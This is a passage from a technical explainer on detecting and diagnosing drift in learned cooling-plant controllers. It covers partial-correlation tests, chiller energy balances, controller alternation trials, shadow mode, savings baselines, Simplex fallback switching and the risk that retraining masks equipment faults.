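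All the fits include past values because an input may take many minutes to have its full effect. The procedure fails if the setpoints never change, because the relation between error and input then reflects only the controller's own settings (explained in the earlier section on feedback).

In one simulation, Badwe and colleagues used a controller with three inputs and three outputs and recorded 1,440 one-minute samples. They made the model understate the effect of input 1 on two of the outputs by 50 per cent. The correlations for one of these outputs were:

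| Input | Is its model wrong? | Ordinary correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | −0.63 | 0.38 |
| 2 | No | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 3 | No | −0.88 | 0.075 |

Ordinary correlation would have led an engineer to suspect the model for input 3, which was correct. The partial correlations give the right answer, but their size is a better guide here than the significance test. The paper gives a probability of 0.14 that chance alone would produce the partial correlation of 0.075. The usual formula for 1,440 independent samples gives only about 0.004, so a strict test would have flagged a correct model.

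Badwe and colleagues then applied the procedure to a unit that removes sulphur from kerosene at Suncor Energy's plant in Fort McMurray, Canada. Its controller had three inputs and seven outputs, and its performance had deteriorated considerably since late 2006. In 2,000 data points, two of the 19 modelled relations stood out, one linking the reboiler's outlet temperature to the position of a pressure valve and the other linking a reflux flow to the position of a level valve. A group that included two of the same researchers used a different method to fit new models to the same data. They also found these two relations badly wrong, and concluded that the controller's model had the wrong signs, predicting a rise where the plant produced a fall. They attribute this to changes in how the company had run the unit since commissioning two years earlier.

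This is good evidence that the procedure can find a gross error in a real plant. But a wrong sign is much easier to detect than the 20 per cent loss of gain in the valve example, and the researchers already knew that the controller was performing badly.

A small partial correlation does not rule out an error in the model, as Shigi and Kano point out in *Detection of Significant Model-Plant Mismatch Using Stepwise Method for Model-Based Control*. The correlation depends heavily on how much the setpoints and disturbances vary. In the fan example, raising the noise from 0.5 to 2 lowers the partial correlation from 0.51 to 0.15, although the model is as wrong as before.

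The pattern of mismatches across inputs and outputs can hint at the cause. A worn actuator should produce mismatches in every output it affects, while a sensor that reads 10 per cent too high should produce them in one output for every input. A sensor with a constant offset adds the same amount to every error, so it produces no correlation between the errors and the inputs. *Model-plant mismatch detection and model update for a run-of-mine ore milling circuit* (Olivier and Craig, 2013) used partial correlation to locate the mismatch in a simulated ore mill and then corrected the model. Before doing the same in a real plant, an engineer would need to confirm that the sensors were working properly.

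### Deliberate test signals

When routine records contain too little variation, an engineer can introduce some with a test signal. The simplest is a small step in a setpoint. Another is dither, which switches randomly above and below the normal value. Harris and Seppala cite a method by Gustafsson and Graebe that requires a test signal but can distinguish a change in the disturbances from a change in the plant, which the minimum-variance index cannot do.

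How large the test has to be depends on the noise. In the valve example, the gain fell from 1.0 to 0.8 units of cooling per point of opening. An engineer suspends the temperature loop, opens the valve by A points, and compares n cooling readings before the step with n readings after it. A clean valve adds A units of cooling and a fouled one 0.8A, so the difference to detect is 0.2A. If each reading has an independent error of 2 units, the standard error of the comparison is 2√(2/n). For the difference to be three times the standard error,

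n = 1,800/A².

| Step in valve opening | Readings before and after | Total time at one reading every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 450 each | 75 hours |
| 5 points | 72 each | 12 hours |
| 10 points | 18 each | 3 hours |

The heat load would almost certainly change during a 75-hour test, and the engineer could mistake that for an effect of the valve. Switching between the two settings many times helps, because slow changes in load then affect both about equally. Badwe and colleagues switched the setpoints at 20-minute intervals in a simulation of an oil-refining column, a standard benchmark from Shell. Their signal was 20 times as large as the standard deviation of the measurement noise. Their procedure found the one relation with a 50 per cent gain error, although all the others were wrong by 10 per cent.

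Testing wastes energy or lowers product quality while it lasts. If energy use rises with the square of the distance from the best setting, halving the test step cuts the extra energy used per hour to a quarter but makes the test four times as long, so the total stays the same. The trade-off is worse when the best setting is right at a safety limit, where optimisers often run. The operator then has to back away from the limit by the size of the step, and the hourly loss is roughly proportional to the step. Halving the step halves the hourly loss but still makes the test four times as long, so the total loss doubles.

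Safety-critical plants restrict such tests because even briefly exceeding operating limits could trip equipment or endanger people. If the supply water is already at its 45°F maximum, an engineer may test colder water but not warmer. If the control loop can't be safely suspended, the controller has to keep running during the test. Operators would learn the most about the remaining margin by testing on a hot day near full capacity, but they are least willing to experiment then.

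The 2022 cooling controller occasionally made exploratory decisions, which served as a small built-in test signal. Lippi recommends mathematically constraining a learning network so that its exploration cannot destabilise the plant. Trials that alternate between two controllers also vary the inputs, but they are meant to measure savings rather than find the cause of a change.

### An energy balance across the chiller

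Physics provides a check that needs no learned model. In steady operation, the heat that a chiller takes from the chilled water plus the electric power it draws must equal the heat it releases to the condenser water, apart from small losses. For each water loop,

heat in kW = 4.19 × flow in litres per second × temperature difference in °C.

In the example below, the chilled water flows at 60 litres per second and cools from 12°C to 7°C. The condenser water flows at 72 litres per second and warms by 5°C. In one case, the chilled-water supply sensor starts to read 0.5°C too high. The loop still holds the displayed temperature at 7°C, but the water is really at 6.5°C. (The slight extra power for colder water would raise both sides of the balance equally, so the table leaves it out.)

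| | Healthy | Biased sensor | Fouled condenser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured cooling | 1,257 kW | 1,131 kW | 1,257 kW |
| Electric power | 251 kW | 251 kW | 279 kW |
| Cooling plus power | 1,508 kW | 1,382 kW | 1,536 kW |
| Heat released to condenser water | 1,508 kW | 1,508 kW | 1,536 kW |
| Gap | 0 | −126 kW | 0 |
| Power per kW of measured cooling | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Both faults make the chiller look 11 per cent less efficient, so an efficiency chart could not tell them apart. The energy balance could, because it fails with the sensor fault but still holds for the fouled chiller, which releases the extra power it draws as heat.

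The balance also has a margin of error. If each of the four temperature sensors has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1°C, the gap has a standard deviation of about 56 kW, nearly half the size of the fault in the example. Fixed calibration errors don't average out over time, but an operator who recorded the gap at commissioning can watch for changes from that value.

Comparing the gap at different loads can help an operator identify the faulty instrument, since a single gap is not enough. At constant flow, a 0.5°C bias in the chilled-water sensor causes a gap of 126 kW at any load. A flow meter that reads 10 per cent too low also causes a 126 kW gap at full load, but only 63 kW at half load. *Validating BMS sensors for chiller condition monitoring* develops this approach for building management system sensors, and includes a quantity that can be used to diagnose flow-meter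 faults without knowing the temperature biases.

*Sensor fault detection, diagnosis and estimation* (2005) describes a statistical alternative, principal-component analysis, which learns how a chiller's measurements normally vary together. It then identifies the sensor that breaks the pattern and estimates its bias. The paper validates the method on a real building's chiller plant with deliberately introduced sensor faults. Equipment fouling could also change this pattern, a weakness the energy balance does not have.

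The energy balance is a familiar check. The *Periodic Energy Audit (PEA) Code* (2020) from Singapore's building authority, BCA, includes a method for determining a chilled-water plant's heat balance under actual operating conditions.

An even simpler check is to compare two sensors on the same water. At the site where Luo and colleagues tested their controller, all chillers fed one common pipe, so when only one chiller was running, its outlet sensor and the sensor on the pipe should have given the same reading. The team plotted the two readings against each other and found that they did not always match. In one case, the relation jumped when someone recalibrated the chiller sensors. They note that even perfect sensors may differ a little because they sit in slightly different places. A change in the difference is therefore more informative than the difference itself, and an operator needs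 a third measurement to tell which sensor is wrong.

### Replaying stored inputs through the software

A software change is the easiest cause to rule out. At commissioning, the operator stores perhaps a thousand sets of sensor readings and the model's outputs for them. After an alarm, the operator runs the same readings through the deployed system. A frozen model should reproduce its old outputs apart from rounding, so any larger difference means the software has changed. The test takes minutes and does not disturb the plant.

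Replaying the stored model inputs tests only the model. Replaying the raw sensor messages also tests the code that converts units, fills gaps and puts the readings in order. Luo and colleagues found sensors whose units differed from those in the constraint definitions. With such a mismatch, water at 12°C (about 54°F) would wrongly pass an upper limit of 45°F, because the software would compare 12 with 45. Their system also filled short gaps with earlier readings, using an adjustable look-back period. To test such a setting, the stored data must include timestamps and missing values.

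Replay does not cover what happens after the model chooses an action. During that system's live trials, engineers repeatedly changed the software that turned the controller's actions into equipment commands. To catch a fault in that software, an operator has to compare the logged actions with the commands the equipment received.

A model that retrains every day will give different answers to old inputs even when nothing is wrong. The operator can instead replay the data through an archived version of the model using the current data pipeline, which tests everything except the new weights. To test the new weights, Luo and colleagues ran a few dozen checks of the model's responses and averaged the gap between the expected and predicted effects. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

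### How far these methods carry over to learned controllers

The energy balance, the sensor comparison and the replay do not depend on the form of the model, so they work as well for a neural network. Partial correlation is harder to transfer because it assumes that an input has the same effect under all conditions. Luo and colleagues' data show that, in similar outdoor conditions, two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons (roughly 700 kW of cooling) but less at 800 tons. These opposite effects could nearly cancel in a correlation over all loads, so an analyst would have to test each range of loads separately, with less data in each.

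Badwe and colleagues assume that setpoint changes are unrelated to disturbances, which is plausible when a separate economic program sets the targets. But a learned supervisory controller picks its setpoints from current measurements, so the same hot afternoon affects both the setpoints and the model's error. The controller's random exploratory changes are more useful for diagnosis, provided the log marks them.

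The industrial evidence for partial correlation comes from a conventional predictive controller. Lippi's 2026 simulations involve neural networks, but they cover how a network's own errors arise, not how to tell a bad sensor from worn equipment. For now, operators of learned controllers have more reason to trust the physical and software checks than a statistical diagnosis.

### Which signals move under each cause

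The table assumes one cause at a time, a frozen model and a sensor with a constant bias. Causes can coincide, as when a service crew cleans a condenser and recalibrates its sensors on the same day. A software update that changes the units of a reading would also look like a sensor fault in the first two rows, until the operator replayed the raw messages and found the change.

| Signal | Supply sensor reads high | Fouled condenser | New demand pattern | Software change |
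|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy balance | Breaks | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Difference between two sensors on the same water | Shifts | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Measured cooling load | Falls, though real demand has not | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged |
| Power per unit of measured cooling, at the same load, weather and setpoints | Appears to rise | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Minimum-variance index of the local loop | Unchanged | May fall | May change | May change |
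| Plant's response to a small test step | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged at the same load | Unchanged if the step bypasses the new software |
| Replay of stored inputs | Same outputs | Same outputs | Same outputs | Different outputs, if the change is in the replayed part |

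## Is the learned controller still better than the one it replaced?

A drift alarm shows that a plant no longer behaves as its model predicts, but the operator also has to decide whether the learned controller is still worth keeping. Suppose a plant used 100 units of energy a day under its old rules and 90 under the learned controller, and after a year of fouling it uses 99 under the learned controller. The saving is still 10 per cent if the plant would now use 110 under the old rules, but only about 2 per cent if it would use 101. The residual is the same in both cases because it compares the plant's behaviour with the model's prediction, not with how the plant would perform under the old rules.

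The saving on any day is

energy the old controller would have used − energy the learned controller used.

A plant runs one controller at a time, so the operator can measure only that controller's performance. Operators commonly estimate how the other would have performed by alternating the controllers, running one in shadow mode, or predicting the old controller's energy use with a statistical baseline.

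### Alternating between two controllers

*Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* (Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues, 2012) points out that two controllers tested in the same building on different days never face equivalent conditions, because weather and occupancy vary so much. Luo and colleagues reduced this problem in their cooling trials by switching every day between the learned controller and Trane's rules. They also discarded data from the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller's actions were still affecting the plant.

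They then sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the controllers only within the same group. If s is the percentage saving in a group and w is the share of time the plant spent there,

overall saving = Σ ws, summed over the groups.

An invented example shows why this matters:

| Hours | Old rules | Learned controller | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 kW | 360 kW | 10% |
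| Hot | 600 kW | 570 kW | 5% |

Suppose by chance 70 per cent of the hours under the old rules were mild, but only 50 per cent of those under the learned controller were. The plain averages are then 460 and 465 kW, so the learned controller appears to use more energy. Of all the hours combined, 60 per cent were mild, so matching gives a saving of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 per cent.

In these three-month trials, the learned controller saved about 9 and 13 per cent at the two sites while keeping measured quantities within their limits about as often as the old rules did, so the savings did not come simply from cooling less. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant. But where the old rules are badly tuned, part of the saving would come from replacing bad tuning. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?*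 (2024) recommends tuning the existing controls before any comparison, so that the new controller is not credited with savings that a simple service would have achieved.

Alternation assumes that one controller's effects don't carry over into the other's days. Two hours may be too short for a heavy concrete building that stores heat overnight. Matching by load assumes that the controllers don't change the load, which is only approximately true if one supplies warmer water.

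Alternating between the two controllers cannot detect a change that affects both equally. If fouling raises energy use by 10 per cent under either one, the percentage saving stays the same. The comparison of the controllers remains correct, but the tests for a worsening plant are still needed.

An operator could avoid switching between controllers by running them at the same time in different rooms. However, heat flows between neighbouring rooms, so a controller that lets its rooms get warmer draws some cooling from the rooms next door. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) finds that ignoring this heat flow can lead to large overestimates of savings.

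### Repeating the trial

A single trial gives the average saving over its duration, so an operator has to repeat it to detect a decline. At one of the two sites, the cumulative saving rose during the trial, which ran from July to the start of November 2021. Luo and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the model had more data, engineers had fixed software faults, and autumn weather left more room for improvement. The controller saved more in cool weather and at low load, perhaps because it has fewer choices when equipment is near full capacity. If the trial had run from spring into summer, the saving might have fallen without any drift.

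Successive trials should therefore be compared group by group. In the example above, a hotter year with only 40 per cent mild hours would reduce the overall saving from 8 to 7 per cent, even if the controller worked as well as before. A fall in the saving during mild hours from 10 to 6 per cent would be a better sign of drift.

The main cost is the saving the operator gives up while the old rules run. If the learned controller saves 10 per cent, a three-month trial with 45 days under the old rules costs 4.5 days' worth of energy, or about 1.2 per cent of the year's total. A cheaper design would run the old rules on one randomly chosen day in ten throughout the year, which costs 1 per cent. With daily noise of 5 percentage points, as in the earlier numerical example, and independent days, the standard error would be

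5 × √(1/36.5 + 1/328.5) = 0.87 points,

compared with 1.05 for the three-month trial. The year-round design is slightly more precise and covers every season, but it takes a year to reach that precision. Either way, someone has to maintain the old rules. If nobody adjusts them after the plant changes, the learned controller will look better over time without improving.

*Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits*, from UC Berkeley, tested random switching on two years of hourly data from 639 buildings. The study calculated the effect of a hypothetical change to the chilled-water temperature, so the true saving was known. Random switching typically needed 36 weeks, compared with 104 for the usual before-and-after method, and its estimates were more accurate by a median of 74 per cent. It also came much closer to the true saving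 when occupancy changed during the test. Because no real controller was changed, the study is better evidence about the statistics than about the practical difficulties of switching a real plant.

The Center for the Built Environment's *Novel M&V* (2024), which describes an earlier study of random switching in a Chicago building, notes that conventional savings estimates become outdated. Continued switching lets the operator keep updating them.

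### What shadow mode leaves out

In shadow mode, one controller runs the plant while the other only logs its commands. This is a safe way to find crashes, slow responses and commands outside the permitted limits, and it shows how often the two controllers disagree. To estimate savings from the log, an operator has to assume that a model or past records correctly describe how the plant would have responded to the logged commands.

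The log does not show how the plant would respond to the learned controller's commands. Suppose a room is at 25°C, the old controller holds the cooling valve at 50 per cent and the learned one would open it to 60. Five minutes later, the sensors record the temperature after an opening of 50 per cent, and the learned controller bases its next command on that reading. After an hour, the log contains twelve commands from the learned controller, each a reaction to conditions that the old controller created. Because none of these commands reached the valve, the log cannot show the action error that Lippi describes, in which a network's own commands move the plant away from its training data.

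Statisticians sometimes try to fill this gap by giving more weight to old records in which the running controller happened to do what the other would have done. The weight for a command a after a history h is

probability that the learned controller chooses a / probability that the old controller chose a.

If the old controller opened the valve to 60 per cent in a tenth of such situations and the learned one always would, each matching record counts ten times. But if the old controller never did so, there are no records to reweight, and the denominator, the old controller's probability of choosing that action, is zero. Trane's deterministic rules, for example, never varied many of the actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) adds that a causal reading of such estimates requires sequential exchangeability, roughly the condition that the log includes everything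 that influenced both the commands and their results. The condition would fail if, for example, sunshine influenced both but was not measured.

Once the learned controller has taken over, an operator can run the old rules in shadow mode to see what they would command, but not how much energy the plant would use under them. If the learned controller is frozen, growing disagreement with the old rules is a useful hint that conditions have changed, but it does not show which of the two is better.

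### The 2026 hotel system in shadow mode

Ali and colleagues describe a system with three learned parts: a model that forecasts the next temperature, a valve controller and a baseline for energy savings. They tested the parts at two different hotels, which makes the results easy to misread.

At the first hotel, the team replayed eighteen months of records through the forecaster, which updates itself every five minutes. Its average error was 0.38°C for air-handling units, 0.45°C for fresh-air units and 0.16°C for fan-coil units, the small units in individual rooms. Errors did not trend upward over the last 25 days. This is good evidence that the forecaster keeps up with changes in the building, but the valve controller could still waste energy even when the forecasts are accurate.

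The valve controller has run in shadow mode on 104 units at that hotel since 19 September 2026. It tended to call for more cooling in warmer rooms, with a correlation of 0.55 between its output and room temperature. Its output tended to jump between extremes for the fan-coil units, which it had not trained on properly. Their fans were off in 23 per cent of cycles, whereas the training data showed them as always on. The hotel's energy meter was awaiting repair, so the system could not calculate an energy figure.

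The shadow results may understate how far the learned controller would depart from the old controls in live operation. A safety rule limits each command to within 10 percentage points of the last command the equipment executed. In shadow mode, that last command always comes from the old controls, so the learned controller's logged commands stay close to theirs. In live operation, the limit would apply to the learned controller's own previous command, so a series of small steps could move the valve much further from where the old controls would have left it.

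The second version of the controller learns every night, and the team set targets in advance for its four weeks of shadow running. One target is for its median command to stay within 5 points of the first version's. This is a sensible check before handing over control, but a copy of the first version would also pass without saving anything more.

In an earlier simulation, a single unit used 90.2 per cent of the energy it had used historically. Ali and colleagues apply this result only to their simulator, which they later abandoned. They say that only a live pilot could establish that the system performs better than the old controls, so it has not yet demonstrated any real saving.

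### A baseline that also drifts

A counterfactual baseline is a model of the old controller's energy use. The analyst fits it to days when the old controls ran the building, applies it to the weather on later days and subtracts the measured energy. The simplest versions assume a fixed daily load plus a cooling load that starts above a certain outdoor temperature:

predicted energy = base load + slope × max(0, outdoor temperature − balance point).

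For their second hotel, Ali and colleagues found a balance point of 20.25°C. With an invented base load of 2,000 kWh and a slope of 150 kWh per degree, the prediction for a day at 30.25°C is 3,500 kWh. If the learned controller uses 3,150 kWh, the calculated saving is 10 per cent.

The method assumes that the building would still respond to the weather as it did when the analyst fitted the model, so it misses changes in the building that are unrelated to the controller. If the hotel had opened a new kitchen that added 200 kWh a day, it would have used 3,700 kWh under the old controls, and the true saving would have been 15 per cent. Touzani, Ravache and colleagues call such changes non-routine events in *Statistical Change Detection of Building Energy Consumption*, and describe identifying and accounting for them as an outstanding challenge.

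Ali and colleagues fitted their baseline only to days run by the old controls. Including days under a learned controller would have lowered the baseline's estimate of energy use and hidden part of the saving. They chose a simple regression with a balance point from 295 candidates. It tied for the best score and beat the best tree-based machine-learning model by about 23 per cent.

The baseline then predicted the total for a held-out period of 46 days to within 0.07 per cent. Some of that accuracy was probably luck. Before retraining, the low end of the range the paper gives for the standard deviation of this baseline's daily errors was 8.6 per cent. If daily errors had that standard deviation and were independent, the error in a 46-day total would typically be 8.6/√46, or 1.3 per cent. Correlated errors would make it larger. With a typical error of 1.3 per cent, an unbiased baseline would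 come within 0.07 per cent about once in 25 such periods.

Over a separate 43-day validation period, the same baseline failed its bias check, with an error of +7.85 per cent when the limit was 5 per cent. Ali and colleagues attribute this to a change in the building. In December 2025, the building used 26 per cent more energy per unit of peak enthalpy (the heat content of the outdoor air, including its moisture) than a year earlier. The old controls were running in both months, so a learned controller could not have caused the increase.

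An error of this size could make a better controller look worse than the one it replaced. Suppose the old controls would now use 100 units, but the outdated baseline predicts only 92.15. A learned controller that uses 90 units truly saves 10 per cent but appears to save only 2.3 per cent. One that uses 95 units truly saves 5 per cent but appears to waste 3 per cent. If the building had instead become more efficient, a controller that saved nothing would have appeared to produce a saving.

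*Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (Gondian and Thiery, 2026) discusses a similar problem in an earlier test on 537 commercial buildings that had not been renovated. The best method's 95 per cent interval contained the true yearly energy use only 71 per cent of the time. The researchers who ran the test blamed the treatment of correlated errors, but Gondian and Thiery point out that some of the buildings may have changed. Their own method gave consistent intervals on thousands of simulated buildings, which supports their statistics but cannot show how often real buildings change.

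Simulated baselines seem to need even more caution. According to *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024), studies that controlled whole buildings but compared them with simulations reported average savings of 26 per cent. The paper suggests systematic overestimation as a possible explanation but did not formally test it.

### How large a loss can an operator see within a season?

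Random error limits a baseline even when the building has not changed. ASHRAE, the US society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes a formula for this in its Guideline 14, which Franconi and Jump (2017), in *Leveraging Smart Meter Data & Expanding Services*, explain. The uncertainty as a fraction of the saving is

(1.26 × t × CV / F) × √((n/n′)(1 + 2/n′)/m),

where F is the saving as a fraction of energy use, CV is the baseline's typical daily error as a fraction of average use, and t is about 1 for 68 per cent confidence. The baseline was fitted to n days, which are worth n′ independent ones, and m is the number of days since the new controller took over.

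Ali and colleagues use a CV of 8.6 per cent, 365 baseline days and a correlation of 0.7 between neighbouring days. The effective number of baseline days is then 365 × 0.3/1.7, or 64. Guideline 14 requires an uncertainty of no more than half the saving at 68 per cent confidence. Setting the formula equal to 0.5 and solving for m gives

m = 27 × (10% / F)² days.

The paper reports that a 10 per cent saving therefore takes about four weeks to measure, and a 5 per cent saving about four months. By the same formula, a 2 per cent saving would take nearly two years. The required confidence is also low. A reported saving of 10 per cent would mean 5 to 15 per cent, with a one-in-three chance that the true saving lies outside that range.

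After a 90-day season, the uncertainty in the estimated saving is about 2.8 percentage points at 68 per cent confidence. If the operator knew the original saving exactly, a loss would need to reach about 5.5 points to be twice that uncertainty. In practice, the operator would have to compare two seasonal estimates, each with its own error, which raises the threshold to about 8 points. A controller that once saved 10 per cent could lose most of its benefit before the operator could clearly detect the loss.

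The hotel does not seem unusually hard to measure. Franconi and Jump fitted daily baselines to 17 large commercial buildings. The median CV was 17 per cent, and the median correlation was 0.31. A building with those values would have an uncertainty of about 3.1 points after 90 days.

Alternation does better because neighbouring days share much of their error, which cancels when the operator compares them. The table applies the hotel's noise and correlation to two 90-day periods and assumes no carry-over between days.

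| Method | Standard error in one season | Loss between two seasons equal to twice its standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller every day, compared with the baseline | 2.8 points | 7.8 points |
| Controller chosen at random each day | 1.8 points | 5.1 points |
| One day of each in every pair, in random order | 1.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Strict daily alternation | 0.8 points | 2.2 points |

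The first row includes the guideline's correction factor of 1.26. Applying it to the other rows would not change their order. Even strict alternation would have trouble detecting the drift in the earlier numerical example, which adds only 1.8 points in 90 days. If all of that drift were lost benefit, two alternation trials a year apart would clearly show the loss.

These figures cover only random error. Franconi and Jump list unaccounted changes in load or operation among the uncertainties that the formula omits. The hotel's bias of 7.85 per cent was as large as the smallest loss in the table's first row, and waiting longer would not reduce it. Refitting the baseline to recent days under the old controls would correct this, and Ali and colleagues plan to do so every quarter. But once a learned controller runs the building full time, there are no recent days under the old controls to use.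 Their planned pilot alternates the controllers from day to day, which would provide both a direct comparison and fresh data for the baseline.

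## What should an operator do when drift is detected?

After a drift alarm, the operator can investigate while the controller keeps running, restrict the controller's range, switch to a fallback controller, recalibrate or repair equipment, or retrain the model. Slow drift usually leaves time to investigate first. In the first section's numerical example, a week's delay adds only 0.14 percentage points to the mean error. Retraining too soon could remove the evidence of a fault. If the plant is already close to a limit, the operator should switch to the fallback controller before looking for the cause.

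| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate, with the controller running | The plant is well inside its limits | Any waste continues in the meantime |
| Restrict the controller's range | The model still predicts well in familiar conditions | The plant gives up some savings |
| Hand over to the fallback controller | The plant is near a limit | The fallback depends on the same worn equipment and sensors |
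| Recalibrate or repair | Checks point to a sensor or a machine | The model may have learned to allow for the old fault |
| Retrain | The change is permanent and engineers understand it | A fault can disappear from view |

In 2018, Gamble and Gao wrote that Google had deliberately restricted its data-centre controller to a narrow operating range from the start, giving up some energy savings, and would widen the range as the technology matured. An operator who suspects drift can narrow the range again. For example, if the supply water now runs 1°F warmer than the model predicts, lowering the software limit from 45 to 44°F keeps the actual temperature at or below 45°F. Colder water takes more energy to produce, but the plant stays within its limit while engineers look for the cause.

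### The Simplex arrangement

Simplex is a standard design for handing over control. Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, describe its three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a verified baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. In a cooling plant, the learned controller would be the advanced one and the fallback would be the baseline. The fallback may be much less efficient, since Simplex does not require the two controllers to do equivalent jobs, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes.

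A typical cycle runs as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module estimates the worst state the plant could reach before the next check.
3. It tests whether the fallback could still recover from that state without breaking a limit.
4. If the fallback could recover, the command goes to the plant. If not, the fallback takes over.
5. After the plant has recovered, the module can return control to the learned controller.

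The switch has to act early because of the third step. If it acted only once a room reached its temperature limit, the room would keep warming past the limit while the fallback opened the cooling valve.

Damare and colleagues carry out this test with a barrier certificate, a function h of the plant's state that stays positive wherever the fallback can keep the plant safe. The module switches if h might reach zero before the next check. It extrapolates from the current value of h and its rates of change, roughly

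h after time Δ ≈ h + h′Δ + ½h″Δ²,

and allows for the error in this approximation. They applied the method to a microgrid, a small local power network, with a neural controller trained by reinforcement learning. It kept the network safe even when an attacker interfered with the neural controller, and the switching conditions were not overly cautious. However, the proof covers the plant as the equations describe it, and a plant that wears out gradually stops matching those equations.

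The learned controller may also stop responding. *Physical AI* warns against repeating the last command indefinitely and recommends that commands expire. A valve opening that suits a cool morning, for instance, could be far too small by mid-afternoon.

### How fouling uses up the margin

The room with the fouled cooling valve shows how slow drift undermines a switch to the fallback. Suppose the heat load is 70 units, the temperature limit is 27°C, and the room warms by 0.005°C a minute for each unit of heat that the valve fails to remove. The safety envelope stops the learned controller from closing the valve below 30 per cent. The decision module checks the temperature every five minutes, and the fallback opens the valve by 5 points a minute to avoid a sudden change. In the worst case, the learned controller is holding the valve at 30 per cent and the temperature passes the switching point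 just after a check.

| | Clean (gain 1.0) | Fouled (gain 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat not removed with the valve at 30% | 40 units | 46 units |
| Warming before the next check | 1.0°C | 1.15°C |
| Valve opening that stops the warming | 70% | 87.5% |
| Time the fallback takes to reach it | 8 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Further warming in that time | 0.8°C | 1.3°C |
| Highest safe switching temperature | 25.2°C | 24.5°C |

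Engineers who verified the fallback on the clean plant would set the switch at 25.2°C. After fouling, the same setting would let the room reach about 27.7°C in the worst case. Nobody would notice this in normal operation. If the learned controller usually holds the room at 23°C, the temperature never reaches the switching point, and the record contains no violations of the safety envelope.

On a hot day, a load of 85 units would exceed the fouled valve's capacity, and the room would warm by 1.5°C an hour under any controller, however low the switching temperature. The operator would have to start another chiller or reduce the load.

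*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) proposes recalculating, while the plant runs, the region from which a fallback controller can recover. The method estimates which parameter values are possible during the recovery and checks the plant's state against the region for those values. It can choose among several fallback controllers and gives priority to the one that recovers fastest, so that the high-performance controller can resume sooner. In the example, recalculating the region would lower the switching temperature as the valve fouled, but only if the estimate of the gain was up to date. With an outdated gain of 1.0, the calculation would still give 25.2°C.

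A simpler precaution is to set the switch for the worst condition that maintenance staff would tolerate. If they always clean the valve before the gain falls below 0.8, a setting of 24.5°C stays safe at this load, though it causes more handovers while the valve is clean.

### Thresholds in two recent systems

In the simulated power network described earlier, Zhang's system hands over to a conventional optimiser when the outputs of the neural networks in its ensemble differ too much. The optimiser finds the cheapest settings for the current period that satisfy the power network's limits.

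To choose the threshold, Zhang took situations that the controller had not trained on and compared its long-run results with those of a reference policy. States in which the controller did much worse counted as critical. Zhang then calculated the disagreement in each critical state and set the threshold at a low quantile of these scores:

threshold = the score that a share ε of critical states fall below.

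With 200 critical states and ε = 10 per cent, the threshold would be close to the 20th-lowest score, and about 180 states would trigger a handover. In the tests, the 10 per cent setting handed over in about three-quarters of episodes. It removed most of the excess constraint cost and recovered 90.7 per cent of the lost reward.

Handovers are so frequent because the rule limits missed critical states but not unnecessary handovers. Any harmless state that scores above the threshold triggers one. An operator could instead set the threshold at a high quantile of the scores from healthy operation, which would limit unnecessary handovers but not missed critical states.

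Zhang also had to calibrate every trained model separately, because the size of the disagreement is not comparable between ensembles. A plant would need a new threshold each time it retrained its model. None of the critical states involved worn equipment, so the 10 per cent miss rate may not hold for equipment in that condition. Ageing cables could also make the optimiser's model of the network wrong.

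The hotel system of Ali and colleagues automatically demotes the learned controller to shadow mode when the measured violation rate, presumably the share of readings outside the comfort range, reaches 0.60. Promotion requires at least five hours and a predicted violation rate below 0.40, unless an operator decides otherwise. The gap between 0.40 and 0.60 helps keep the system from switching back and forth.

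A threshold of 0.60 seems lenient. In the team's simulation of a single unit, comfort violations fell from 57.4 per cent under the historical controls to 42.3 per cent under the learned controller. If the thresholds use the same definition, the controller could lose its whole advantage in comfort before the rule demoted it. The simulated controller also would not have met the target for promotion. The rule would therefore work better as a last safeguard than as a drift alarm.

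The length of the measuring period matters too. A controller with a true violation rate of 0.42 would have a measured rate of at least 0.60 in about 8 per cent of one-hour periods, each with 12 independent readings, but almost never over a whole day. The learned controller has run only in shadow mode, so the rule has not yet been used to remove it from control of a working valve.

A safety envelope sits below this rule and has no learned part, so retraining cannot loosen its limits. It restricts how far each command can move, ignores very small changes, and holds a command for three cycles.

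### What retraining can hide

In the earlier example of the fouled condenser, a chiller's average power rose from 460 to 515 kW. A model retrained on the fouled chiller would predict 515 kW and the residual would return to zero, so an operator judging by the residual would think the problem was solved. But the chiller would still use 55 kW more than it should, which is about 480,000 kWh a year and costs $48,000 at 10 cents per kWh.

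*Physical AI* describes the same risk in robots: retraining after every deviation can teach a model to compensate for a deteriorating machine. It recommends matching the remedy to the cause. A loose camera mount needs repair and recalibration, while more training may be justified if the robot repeatedly fails on a new type of object that it sees correctly. In a cooling plant, a permanent rise in server load might similarly justify retraining.

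Retraining can still be useful as a temporary measure. If the condenser can't be cleaned until a winter shutdown, a model fitted to the fouled chiller will probably choose better setpoints until then. The operator should leave the fault open in the maintenance records and keep the old model, which may fit the chiller better than the new one after the cleaning.

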